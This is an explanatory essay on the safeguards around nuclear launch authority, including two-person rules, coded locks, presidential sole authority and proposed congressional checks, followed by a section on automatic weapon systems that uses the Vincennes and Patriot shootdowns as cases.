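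Taking the codes back is slow because new ones have to be physically delivered to every missile base and submarine. A base often needs a full day to change its codes, and a submarine may take days or weeks just to reach port. Blair and colleagues conclude that limited nuclear war is incompatible with tight control, and that the United States should rely less on plans for one. Their account of what a president would do in those minutes is speculative, but a code that a crew has already received is certainly hard to recall. Codes that expired after an hour would help, but a submarine that received its order late could not obey it.

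### Two people, and two launch centres

In a Minuteman launch centre, each officer has a key, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Two officers in the same bunker might still conspire, so the missiles also need a launch command from a second centre. Officers call each centre's command a "vote". Five crews of two control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch them.

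To see why two votes are required, rather than one or three, suppose that each of the five crews independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going rogue with everything it needs to vote, and that an enemy attack would have a 50% chance of disabling each centre.

| Votes required | Chance that enough crews go rogue to launch | Chance that a proper order fails after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 3% |
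| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 19% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 50% |

The second vote reduces the danger of a rogue launch by a factor of 5,000 and lowers reliability by 16 percentage points. The third lowers reliability by another 31 points to reduce a danger that is already very small. The invented numbers matter less than the assumption that the crews are independent. Two crews that were deceived by the same forged order, or that shared a grievance, would both vote to launch. The third vote therefore adds much less protection in practice than in the table.

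According to the National Security Archive, safety experts thought that arming a bomb on American bombers was too easy, so they added a switch in a separate place in the cockpit. A second crew member then had to confirm the intention to release the bomb.

Two-person control requires both people to be awake. According to Blair (2015), a former launch officer, crew members routinely slept on duty in violation of the rule, and the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

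### The dispute over the all-zero code

A crew that needs an unlock code from outside cannot launch on its own, even if both officers agree to. People have long disputed whether Minuteman crews needed such a code before 1977.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks on Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. By Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to 00000000, because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks hindering an authorised one. The launch checklist required crews to check that every digit was set to zero. "Who the hell authorized that?" McNamara asked on learning that everyone had known the combination, according to an extract in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

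Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also explained that a launch takes two separate steps, unlocking the missile and then commanding it to launch from two centres, and that the codes are not kept in those centres.

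Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the code switches on the unlocking panel are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of the time had the crew turn a switch but included no step for dialling a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position to be replaced by a real code in wartime. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the manual of March 1978.

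The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, in a passage that Blair quotes, is stronger evidence still. It describes removing the unlock code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability", and fitting a panel that would work only with a code sent from outside. This settles the most important point in Blair's favour, because it shows that before 1977 a crew had the unlock code in its bunker, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's description fits the later system, and its denial may be true only in the narrow sense that no crew ever unlocked a missile to fire it in war.

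McNamara may have assumed more than had been decided. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision about locks on Minuteman missiles until a feasibility study was ready.

Accounts also differ on why the change came in 1977. Blair says the Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Officers would then be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two sleep and needed a technical substitute for the second officer keeping watch. Bellovin credits Blair's warning to Congress about the weakness. The official history supports Blair's explanation, though his warning may have helped.

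### Screening the people

Armed forces screen people who handle nuclear weapons for mental illness, drug use, debts and other warning signs, and remove anyone who shows them from that duty. The aim is to catch unstable or disloyal people before the other safeguards have to stop them. Screening can miss someone who deteriorates after passing, and it works poorly on the people at the top. General Thomas Power commanded the US bombers and land-based missiles around 1960, before they had coded controls. One of his subordinates later admitted worrying that Power "was not stable".

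Tests for rare dangers, like alarms for rare attacks, produce mostly false alarms. If 1 officer in 100,000 would try to launch without orders, a test that is right 99% of the time would flag about 1,000 harmless officers for every dangerous one. Commanders can still act on such weak evidence, because moving an officer to another job does little harm. But officers who know they may lose their posts have a reason to hide a problem instead of asking for help.

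In 2014 an Air Force investigation found 11 missile officers guilty of using drugs, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Investigators then discovered cheating on the monthly proficiency exams, and 92 officers eventually lost their certification. PBS reported that the Air Force removed nine mid-level commanders at the base and accepted the resignation of its top commander. Two-person control relies on officers to object when a colleague breaks a rule, and dozens of officers at this base had apparently broken one together, though cheating in an exam is far less serious than an unauthorised missile launch.

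### Devices against accidental detonation

Codes and keys restrict what people can do with a weapon. Other devices protect against accidents, such as a fire or a plane crash, by keeping stray electricity away from the detonators. A *strong link* is a switch that blocks all power unless it receives a particular signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a part that fails early in a fire and disables the weapon, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. An *environmental sensing device* keeps a missile warhead from arming until it has detected the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

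American designers aim for less than one chance in a billion of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident. To meet the second figure, they use two strong links, each of which should fail less than once in a thousand accidents. Multiplying the two gives one in a million only if nothing makes both links fail together, so designers make one link respond to a coded signal from the operator and the other to the motions of flight.

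Older weapons had less protection. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it came down by parachute. Laboratory investigators concluded that a single switch, still in its "safe" position, had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority, despite numerous close calls. But William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories for decades, wrote that the risk cannot be zero and "cannot ever be really known". Even good devices do not stop the ordinary explosives in a bomb from going off and scattering plutonium, and they do not stop someone who arms a weapon in the proper way from detonating it.

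Stevens also recorded some of the friction with the military. When Sandia's engineers presented the sensing devices to the Air Force as "goofproofers", officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

### Codes held centrally, or authority given in advance

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code to a weapon's lock, down to the officer guarding the weapon. If only one headquarters holds the code and an attack has an 80% chance of destroying it, the attack will probably leave the weapons unusable. With five such headquarters, the chance of losing them all falls to 33%, but someone could misuse the code from any of the five.

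President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, Eisenhower approved the principle in 1957 and then spent more than two years tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor, and they could not delegate it to lower commanders without presidential approval.

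A commander's authority depended on the target. According to the National Security Archive, he could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, he had to make every effort to consult the president, short of losing his command. If he couldn't reach the president, the head of the Strategic Air Command could strike Soviet territory. After an attack on American forces abroad, a commander could strike the attackers but not automatically the Soviet Union.

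The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so a general in Germany whose army was collapsing under a tank assault could have started a nuclear war. President Clinton later withdrew the authority, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said parts of it still existed.

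Delegating authority to fire permits some uses of weapons that would otherwise be unauthorised, but those uses can still be hasty. A commander who misreads a radar and fires under delegated authority has broken no rule, and no lock will stop him, because he must hold the codes to use that authority.

Submarines make the choice harder because messages reach them slowly and unreliably. The US Navy long argued that its missiles needed no coded locks, since no foreigners had custody of them and nobody was likely to capture one at sea. It also argued that with locks, a lost message could leave a whole boat unable to fire. The Navy relied instead on a launch procedure that involved several keys and most of the crew. A safety review of the Polaris missile found that a knowledgeable crew member might still be able to cause a launch, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In the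 1990s it accepted coded control. The crew now needs codes that come with the order, and two senior officers must fetch the firing key from a safe.

Britain still uses the older approach. Its Trident submarines have no PALs and depend on the Navy's chain of command, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*. In the 1960s the government's chief scientist wanted firmer controls, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. Two-person control also applies ashore, where the prime minister and a senior deputy must both take part in sending the order, according to SIPRI.

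If an attack destroys the government in London, the submarine's commander opens a letter that the prime minister wrote on taking office. Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort* lists four known options: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Only the third delegates the decision as Eisenhower did. Britain can retaliate even if no headquarters survives, but nothing physical would stop a crew that agreed among themselves to fire.

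India long stored warheads apart from missiles, in the hands of different organisations, so that no single unit held a complete weapon. A thief or rogue officer would need to get hold of both parts. Separation also delays an authorised launch, because a loyal commander must bring the parts together and assemble them, and a country under attack may not have time. India cannot use this method on missile submarines, whose crews need complete weapons on board. Separate storage also does not safeguard conventional missiles kept ready to fire, one of which India accidentally launched into Pakistan in March 2022.

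Pakistan faces a harder problem because some of its nuclear missiles are short-range and would have to operate near the front, like the American weapons in Germany. After 2001 the United States considered sharing its lock technology with Pakistan but decided that the law forbade it. Pakistani officials also feared that the locks would contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. American officials believe that Pakistan has since developed coded locks of its own.

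### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of a crew that nearly fired without orders dates from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew was out of touch with Moscow, and the air on board was hot and foul. In the familiar version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but the rules also required the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, and he refused.

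Much of this account comes from one man, Vadim Orlov, who headed a radio intelligence team on the submarine and told the story publicly some forty years later. Even Orlov did not describe a formal vote. He recalled that Savitsky became furious and ordered the torpedo made ready, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Other veterans of the mission doubted that Savitsky gave such an order.

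In another account from the crew, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and dropping flares. Savitsky thought this was an attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready torpedoes, but then Arkhipov noticed that the Americans were signalling an apology. The rule about three consents is also uncertain, because the captains of the four submarines on the mission remembered their spoken instructions differently. One recalled permission to fire if an attack made a hole in the hull.

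In every version, Arkhipov had a calming influence and was on B-59 only because the brigade's staff had to travel on one of the four boats. No version includes a lock that needed a code from Moscow. With such a lock, Savitsky's temper would have mattered much less, but in a war a submarine out of radio contact could not have fired its torpedo.

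## Checks on the person at the top

In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as *sole authority*. Coded locks stop a crew, a thief or a general from using a weapon without authorisation, but they don't stop a president who has misjudged a crisis from ordering its use. Any check on a hasty presidential order has to come from other people, who might be required to agree to the order or certify that it is legal, or might refuse to carry it out.

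### How an American president orders a strike

A president who wants to retaliate before an attack lands has only minutes, but one who wants to strike first can choose the moment. *First use* means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has used any. According to Blair, an order for first use would go through these steps:

1. The president tells a military aide to set up an emergency conference. The aide is always nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds the war plans and a one-page summary of the main options.
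2. Staff try to connect the defense secretary, the secretary of state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. In past exercises and real incidents, some of them did not join in time. Sometimes none did, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the officer in charge of the nuclear forces.
3. The head of Strategic Command explains the options and their consequences. The president may ask anyone on the call for advice, or no one.
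4. The president chooses an option, usually one prepared in advance. Officers in the Pentagon's command centre have been listening and have already begun to write the order.
5. The president proves his identity with a code, and the command centre sends the order straight to the crews.

Nobody else has to approve the president's launch order. Advisers can try to talk the president out of it during the call, but they can do very little afterwards. Strategic Command receives the order at the same time as the launch crews, and the silo missiles can launch within five minutes of the president's decision, so a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. If the order reached submarines without any earlier rise in alert, their crews would surface to confirm it. That would expose a forged order, but it would not stop a rash one that the president had really given.

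Wellerstein's *NC3 Decision Making* (2019) traces the president's sole authority to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit permission. Sole authority became written policy in 1948. No law specifies who may order nuclear use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 authorises the president only to transfer the weapons from civilian to military custody, and the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. Blair thinks Congress has good legal grounds to forbid first use but considers its power to add people to the president's chain of command debatable.

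### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to join a Minuteman missile crew. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Richard Nixon was then in office, in the middle of the Watergate scandal.

The Air Force took Hering out of training. He got no answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force decided to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being and his commission obliged him to do what was right for the country. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

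General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience. He had assumed there were checks on the president and wanted to hear what they were.

The Air Force had a point that crews should not judge the reasons for an order. A crew in a bunker receives codes that prove who sent the order, but no evidence about the reasons for it. If every crew judged for itself, an enemy might hope that enough of them would refuse, and a crew that believed a false rumour might refuse a proper order. But if crews should not judge the reasons, someone above them should, and the Air Force did not say who.

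During Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon. Blair thinks this may have been prudent, but also unreliable, legally dubious and a bad precedent. The arrangement would have worked only if the officers on duty had obeyed the two secretaries instead of the president.

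### The case for a single decider

The usual argument for sole authority is speed. When missiles are on their way, the president may have six minutes or less to decide, and a second official would have to be found, briefed and persuaded in that time.

Sole authority also supports deterrence. If a strike needs two people's consent, an enemy may try to kill one of them or hope that they disagree. Allies could also come to doubt that the United States would strike. It promises to defend countries such as South Korea and Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is called *extended deterrence*, and some of those countries could build their own if they stopped believing the promise. In The Korea Times' *Bipartisan US Senate bill reaffirms 'ironclad' nuclear deterrence pledge to S. Korea* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly says that "deterrence only works if adversaries believe you mean it." His bill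 with Senator Thom Tillis would restate the commitment.

The historical argument is about civilian control. Truman's officials expected the military to be more willing than civilians to use the bomb in a war, and Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least until the end of the 1960s. Presidents rejected more warlike advice from their generals several times. Giving a general a veto would also let an unelected officer overrule an elected leader, even if the officer used it only for restraint.

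Finally, a single decider cannot share the blame. Members of a group may each go along with a bad decision because they think the others are responsible for it.

These arguments are much stronger for retaliation than for first use. A president who is about to start a nuclear war usually has time to reach a second person, unless an enemy strike seems imminent. Wellerstein points out that requiring two civilians to agree would preserve civilian control just as well as requiring one. An enemy would also gain less by killing the second official if authority then returned to the president alone. The worry about allies is harder to answer. Governments that rely on an American threat of first use have reason to care how many people could block it, and nobody knows how much doubt they would tolerate.

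### Arrangements that involve several people

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how other countries would decide. India announced in 2003 that only its Nuclear Command Authority's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use. Wellerstein places that power in the prime minister as head of the council. It is unclear whether the other members could block an order or would only advise.

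In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal for giving nuclear orders. Analysts believe that at least two of the three must authorise a strike, but they don't know whether the president must be one of them. If not, the minister and the general could launch without him. If so, the arrangement is a check on the president, though a weak one if he chose both of the others and can dismiss them.

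In France, the president reportedly holds half the codes and the senior officer on his personal military staff holds the rest. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. Israeli prime ministers have often held both posts, and in that case another minister takes the second role.

China seems to lack such a rule. An order there is thought to need the consent of the heads of two committees, but the same person currently leads both, so this is a formality. Any country that relies on the consent of two office-holders should forbid one person from holding both offices.

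### What a second consent adds

Suppose a president approves 5% of unjustified strikes and refuses 5% of justified ones, and that a second official with the same error rates must also agree before anyone fires. If they judge independently, both approve an unjustified strike 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Both approve a justified strike 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 9.75%.

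But the official may defer to the president. Suppose he copies the president's decision 80% of the time and thinks for himself only in the remaining 20%. Then

wrongful approval = 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 4.05%

wrongful refusal = 1 − 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 5.95%

The independent official lowers wrongful approvals by 4.75 percentage points and raises wrongful refusals by the same amount. The deferential official changes each by 0.95 points, a fifth as much. He does little good and little direct harm, but a government that believes he is a real check may neglect other precautions.

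The same method works for other arrangements. Everyone in this table has the same 5% error rates, and judges independently except where noted.

| Who must agree | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | 5% | 5% |
| President and one official | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| President and one official who copies 80% of the time | 4.05% | 5.95% |
| President and both of two officials | 0.01% | 14.3% |
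| President and either of two officials | 0.49% | 5.2% |
| Any two of three people | 0.73% | 0.73% |

Requiring the president to get consent from either of two officials gives most of the protection and adds hardly any wrongful refusals, because one stubborn or unreachable official cannot block the order. Allowing any two of these three people to decide would let the two subordinates launch against the president's wishes, although the rule otherwise looks even better.

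Situations that justify using nuclear weapons first are extremely rare, if there are any, so requiring a second person's consent for first use is very likely worth the added risk of blocking a justified order. An order to retaliate after a confirmed nuclear attack is much more likely to be justified. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2023) notes that most American proposals treat first use and retaliation differently.

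In a false alarm, the president believes he is retaliating but would actually be striking first. A consent rule that makes an exception for warnings of attack therefore does nothing to prevent the most familiar kind of hasty launch. Even without the exception, the rule might not help much, because the president and the person whose consent is required would be looking at the same false data.

### Judging the proposals

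**Consent of other officials.** The simplest proposal gives the defense secretary a veto. The president chooses the secretary and can dismiss him, so the secretary is likely to defer. If he refuses, the president can look for someone more willing. In October 1973 Nixon lost an attorney general and a deputy attorney general before a third official agreed to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. But finding a replacement takes time, and the delay could be valuable.

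Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists would instead require the president to get agreement from the first two officials in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. The president cannot dismiss either of them, and the speaker may belong to the other party, so they are less likely to copy the president's decision, though politics could also influence a refusal. If nobody can reach them within a reasonable time, authority returns to the president alone. Someone else would have to decide when that time had passed, because the president could otherwise avoid the check by making little effort to reach them. Requiring only one of the two to agree would keep most of the benefit and prevent many wrongful refusals.

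**Legal certification.** Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the defense secretary confirm that an order for first use came from the president and that the attorney general certify its legality. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals for adding people to the chain, partly because hackers might fake a presidential order. But confirming that the order is real does not protect against a president who gives a rash one.

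The legal part can stop only orders that break the law. If one in five unjustified orders were plainly illegal, an attorney general who caught 95% of those would still let through 81% of all unjustified orders, the same share as the official who copies 80% of the time. Blair warns that certification would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers settled firm guidelines beforehand.

In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Representative Scott Peters describes his bill, which has the defense secretary certify that an order for a first strike is "valid and legal". He says some people will think it ties the president's hands and others will object to its exception for launch on warning, and he calls both points valid.

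**Approval by Congress.** In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums proposed that the president need Congress's permission to use nuclear weapons first. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested requiring a majority vote by a committee of congressional leaders. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed that first use require a declaration of war that expressly authorises a nuclear strike.

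Members of Congress do not work for the president, so they are less likely than his appointees to copy him. But Wellerstein doubts that anyone behind these proposals expects Congress ever to approve first use. If he is right, Congress would almost certainly refuse even if first use were justified. Asking for a vote could also cause a crisis, because the enemy would learn of it and might strike before the vote was over. Congress isn't always more cautious than the president. It has often let presidents wage war, and some members are more belligerent than the president. If Congress did approve first use, the president could still make a terrible decision later, when the crisis had changed.

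Wellerstein also asks what happens once someone else has used a nuclear weapon. A terrorist bomb or a single missile from a small state might free the president to respond without any check.

Requiring approval by Congress is the strictest check on deliberate first use, but in practice it means giving up first use. For a government that wants to keep the option, requiring consent from people the president cannot dismiss is the best of these proposals. Legal certification adds the least. None of them would help much in a false alarm, when a longer delay and a separate source of evidence would help more than another person's approval.

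### Refusing an unlawful order

In late 2017 the head of US Strategic Command and a predecessor said publicly that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. American officers are trained to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, so such a refusal would need no new legislation.

Blair was not convinced, because the Pentagon normally sends the order directly to the crews, and senior commanders might have no chance to refuse it. The generals also spoke only about illegal orders, so a terrible but legal order would still go ahead. They did not explain what would make an order illegal, and they seemed ready to accept the president's own view of whether a threat was imminent. Military lawyers have already approved the existing war plans for certain circumstances, even though the plans include hundreds of targets in cities. An officer ordered to carry out an option from these plans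 would have little reason to think the order plainly unlawful.

Refusal by officers works best against an order given in peacetime for no apparent reason. Wellerstein thinks that people who rely on refusal have a crude picture of bad judgement. Mental illness can be subtle and methodical, and a more likely danger is a president who overreacts to a real crisis, perhaps encouraged by aggressive advisers. Officers would probably carry out an order given in such a crisis, even if many of them thought it was wrong.

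Wellerstein asks why the military's veto, if it has one, should not be made formal. An informal veto makes a crisis even more uncertain, because neither the president nor the enemy knows who might use it. But a formal military veto would weaken civilian control, so it would be better to give the veto to a named civilian.

The requirement for that civilian's consent also has to be enforceable. If it exists only on paper, the officers who send the launch order must be willing to defy a president who ignores it. The command centres hold the codes that go into a launch order, so the government could equip them to send the order only after the second civilian had entered his own code. The officers on duty would then not have to choose between obeying the president and following the rule.

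### American legislation in 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by late 2026. Markey and six other senators introduced the current version of the Markey–Lieu bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, in January 2025. In the spring of 2026, the last action listed for the Senate and House versions was still referral to committee (BillTrack50 and wtfvote.us, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*). Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes*, 2025).

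The campaign began before Donald Trump took office. The first version of the Restricting First Use bill dates from 2016, under President Obama (Council for Livable World, *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use*, 2017). Congressional Democrats later asked President Biden to give up sole authority over nuclear weapons, according to The Blaze's *Democrats call on President Biden to surrender sole control of nuclear weapons*.

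The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the issue more urgent. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. On 15 October Trump said that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. At the end of that month more than 200 groups asked Congress to declare that it does not authorise nuclear use in Iran. They cited a series of threats by Trump, including one in June about "the ultimate alternative", according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*.

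Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill's main provisions. The bill would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The wording is unclear on whether missiles still in flight would count as a strike. If they would, a false alarm that deceived both officials could release the president from the restriction. Otherwise, the bill would also prohibit launch on warning without Congress's approval.

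Congress's record during the war gives little reason to expect that a president would obey such a law. The Associated Press's *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reports that by mid-July Congress had voted more than ten times on resolutions to halt the fighting, without success. Common Dreams reports that both houses did pass one in 2026 ordering an end to hostilities, but that the fighting continued. Sirota answers that the bill would also be useful to military leaders, who could refuse a first-strike order that came without proof that Congress had authorised it. An officer can check whether Congress has voted much more easily than whether the president is sane, but the crews might already have the order by the time anyone checked.

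## Weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves

A president considering a nuclear strike has at least a few minutes, but the crew of a warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. For decades, navies have used guns that can find and shoot at such missiles without anyone's approval.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Other people define these terms differently, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

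### Why speed leads to automatic firing

Suppose a missile flies just above the sea at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The horizon hides it from the ship's radar until it is about 25 kilometres away. It will hit the ship about 83 seconds later.

The crew have less than half of that time to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The missile gets that close after 67 seconds and the interceptor needs 6 seconds to reach it, so the crew must launch within 61 seconds. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a steady track and the crew need another 15 to identify the missile, the officer in charge has 36 seconds to decide.

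| Attack | Detection to impact | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 83 s | 36 s |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s, arriving together | 83 s | 4.5 s for each |
| One missile at 600 m/s | 42 s | 3 s |
| One missile at 900 m/s | 28 s | None |

Doubling the missile's speed removes more than nine-tenths of the decision time, because tracking and identification take as long as before. Crews have even less time with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is the last line of defence on many American warships. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, which the slowest missile in the table covers in five seconds. The crew therefore have to make their decision beforehand, when they choose whether to switch on the gun's automatic mode.

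The earlier rule for waiting shows when it is reasonable to let a weapon fire by itself. Hardly anything harmless flies just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres per second, so there is a high chance that the attack is real, and the ship may be lost if the crew waits. The crew can sensibly let a gun fire by itself at such a target, but insist on much more evidence before firing at an aircraft at 12,000 feet, which could be an airliner.

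### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recordings. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The aircraft was climbing inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left his equipment set to the area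 around the airport.

Fogarty's team blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data. The crew expected an attack and fitted what they saw to that expectation, which psychologists call *scenario fulfilment*.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and firing. He had meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10, while his crew sent radio warnings. The delay did not help because he kept hearing the same wrong reports.

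A person approved the shot, and Aegis was not in an automatic firing mode. The ship lacked a quick way to check spoken reports against the recorded track. The large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small screen and work out whether the numbers were rising. The ship could listen to the civilian distress frequency but not to civilian air traffic control, where the airliner's pilots were talking normally. The crew also trusted the military identification code too much. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but nobody compared the two judgements.

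Rogers also had a recent reason to fear failing to stop an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode, and the ship never fired.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots at aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

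On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's software had classed the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were very broad, covering such missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

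Several other safeguards were missing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery was working alone, without the wider picture a headquarters could have given it. It had not loaded the codes for one type of identification query, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had covered little about false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

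A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar that had locked on to his aircraft, believing it was hostile. The missile destroyed the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody died, but the episode resembled Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, except that the two sides were allies.

On 2 April Patriot missiles brought down an American F/A-18, which the system had classed as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had put launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, so that a battery could not fire until someone made them ready. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. The battery was still in automatic mode, which a commander had authorised, and in Scharre's account it fired without anyone deciding to take that shot.

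In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system. It found that the system operated largely automatically, that crews had learned to trust the software, and that the identification equipment often worked poorly. Relying on automation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

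With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even very good software would raise false alarms. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still report about four friendly aircraft as missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. This is only an illustration, because many flights never came near a battery. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

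The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their system, while the operators in the Tornado case accepted a misclassification by theirs. Requiring a person's approval does not solve either problem unless that person has separate evidence and enough time to use it.

### Limits that designers can set

Designers can also restrict what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and in what circumstances. Each restriction prevents a different kind of mistake and fails in its own way.

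| Design choice | What it prevents | How battle or jamming weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each engagement | Fire at a target that the software has misclassified | A hurried operator approves everything, and a jammed weapon cannot fire |
| A person can veto an engagement | A run of similar mistakes | The operator notices too late, or jamming blocks the veto while the weapon keeps firing |
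| Limits on target type | Attacks on people or on objects of the wrong kind | Decoys and disguise confuse the software, and commanders widen the list after a missed attack |
| Limits on area | Attacks far from the fighting | False satellite-navigation signals lead the weapon outside its boundary |
| Limits on duration | Attacks after civilians return or a ceasefire begins | Commanders set long periods to avoid sending replacements |
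| Self-deactivation | Weapons that stay dangerous after the battle | The timer fails, or its makers set it for too long |
| Default to holding fire | Shots on doubtful evidence or after a fault | The enemy creates doubt on purpose, and frightened crews switch the default off |

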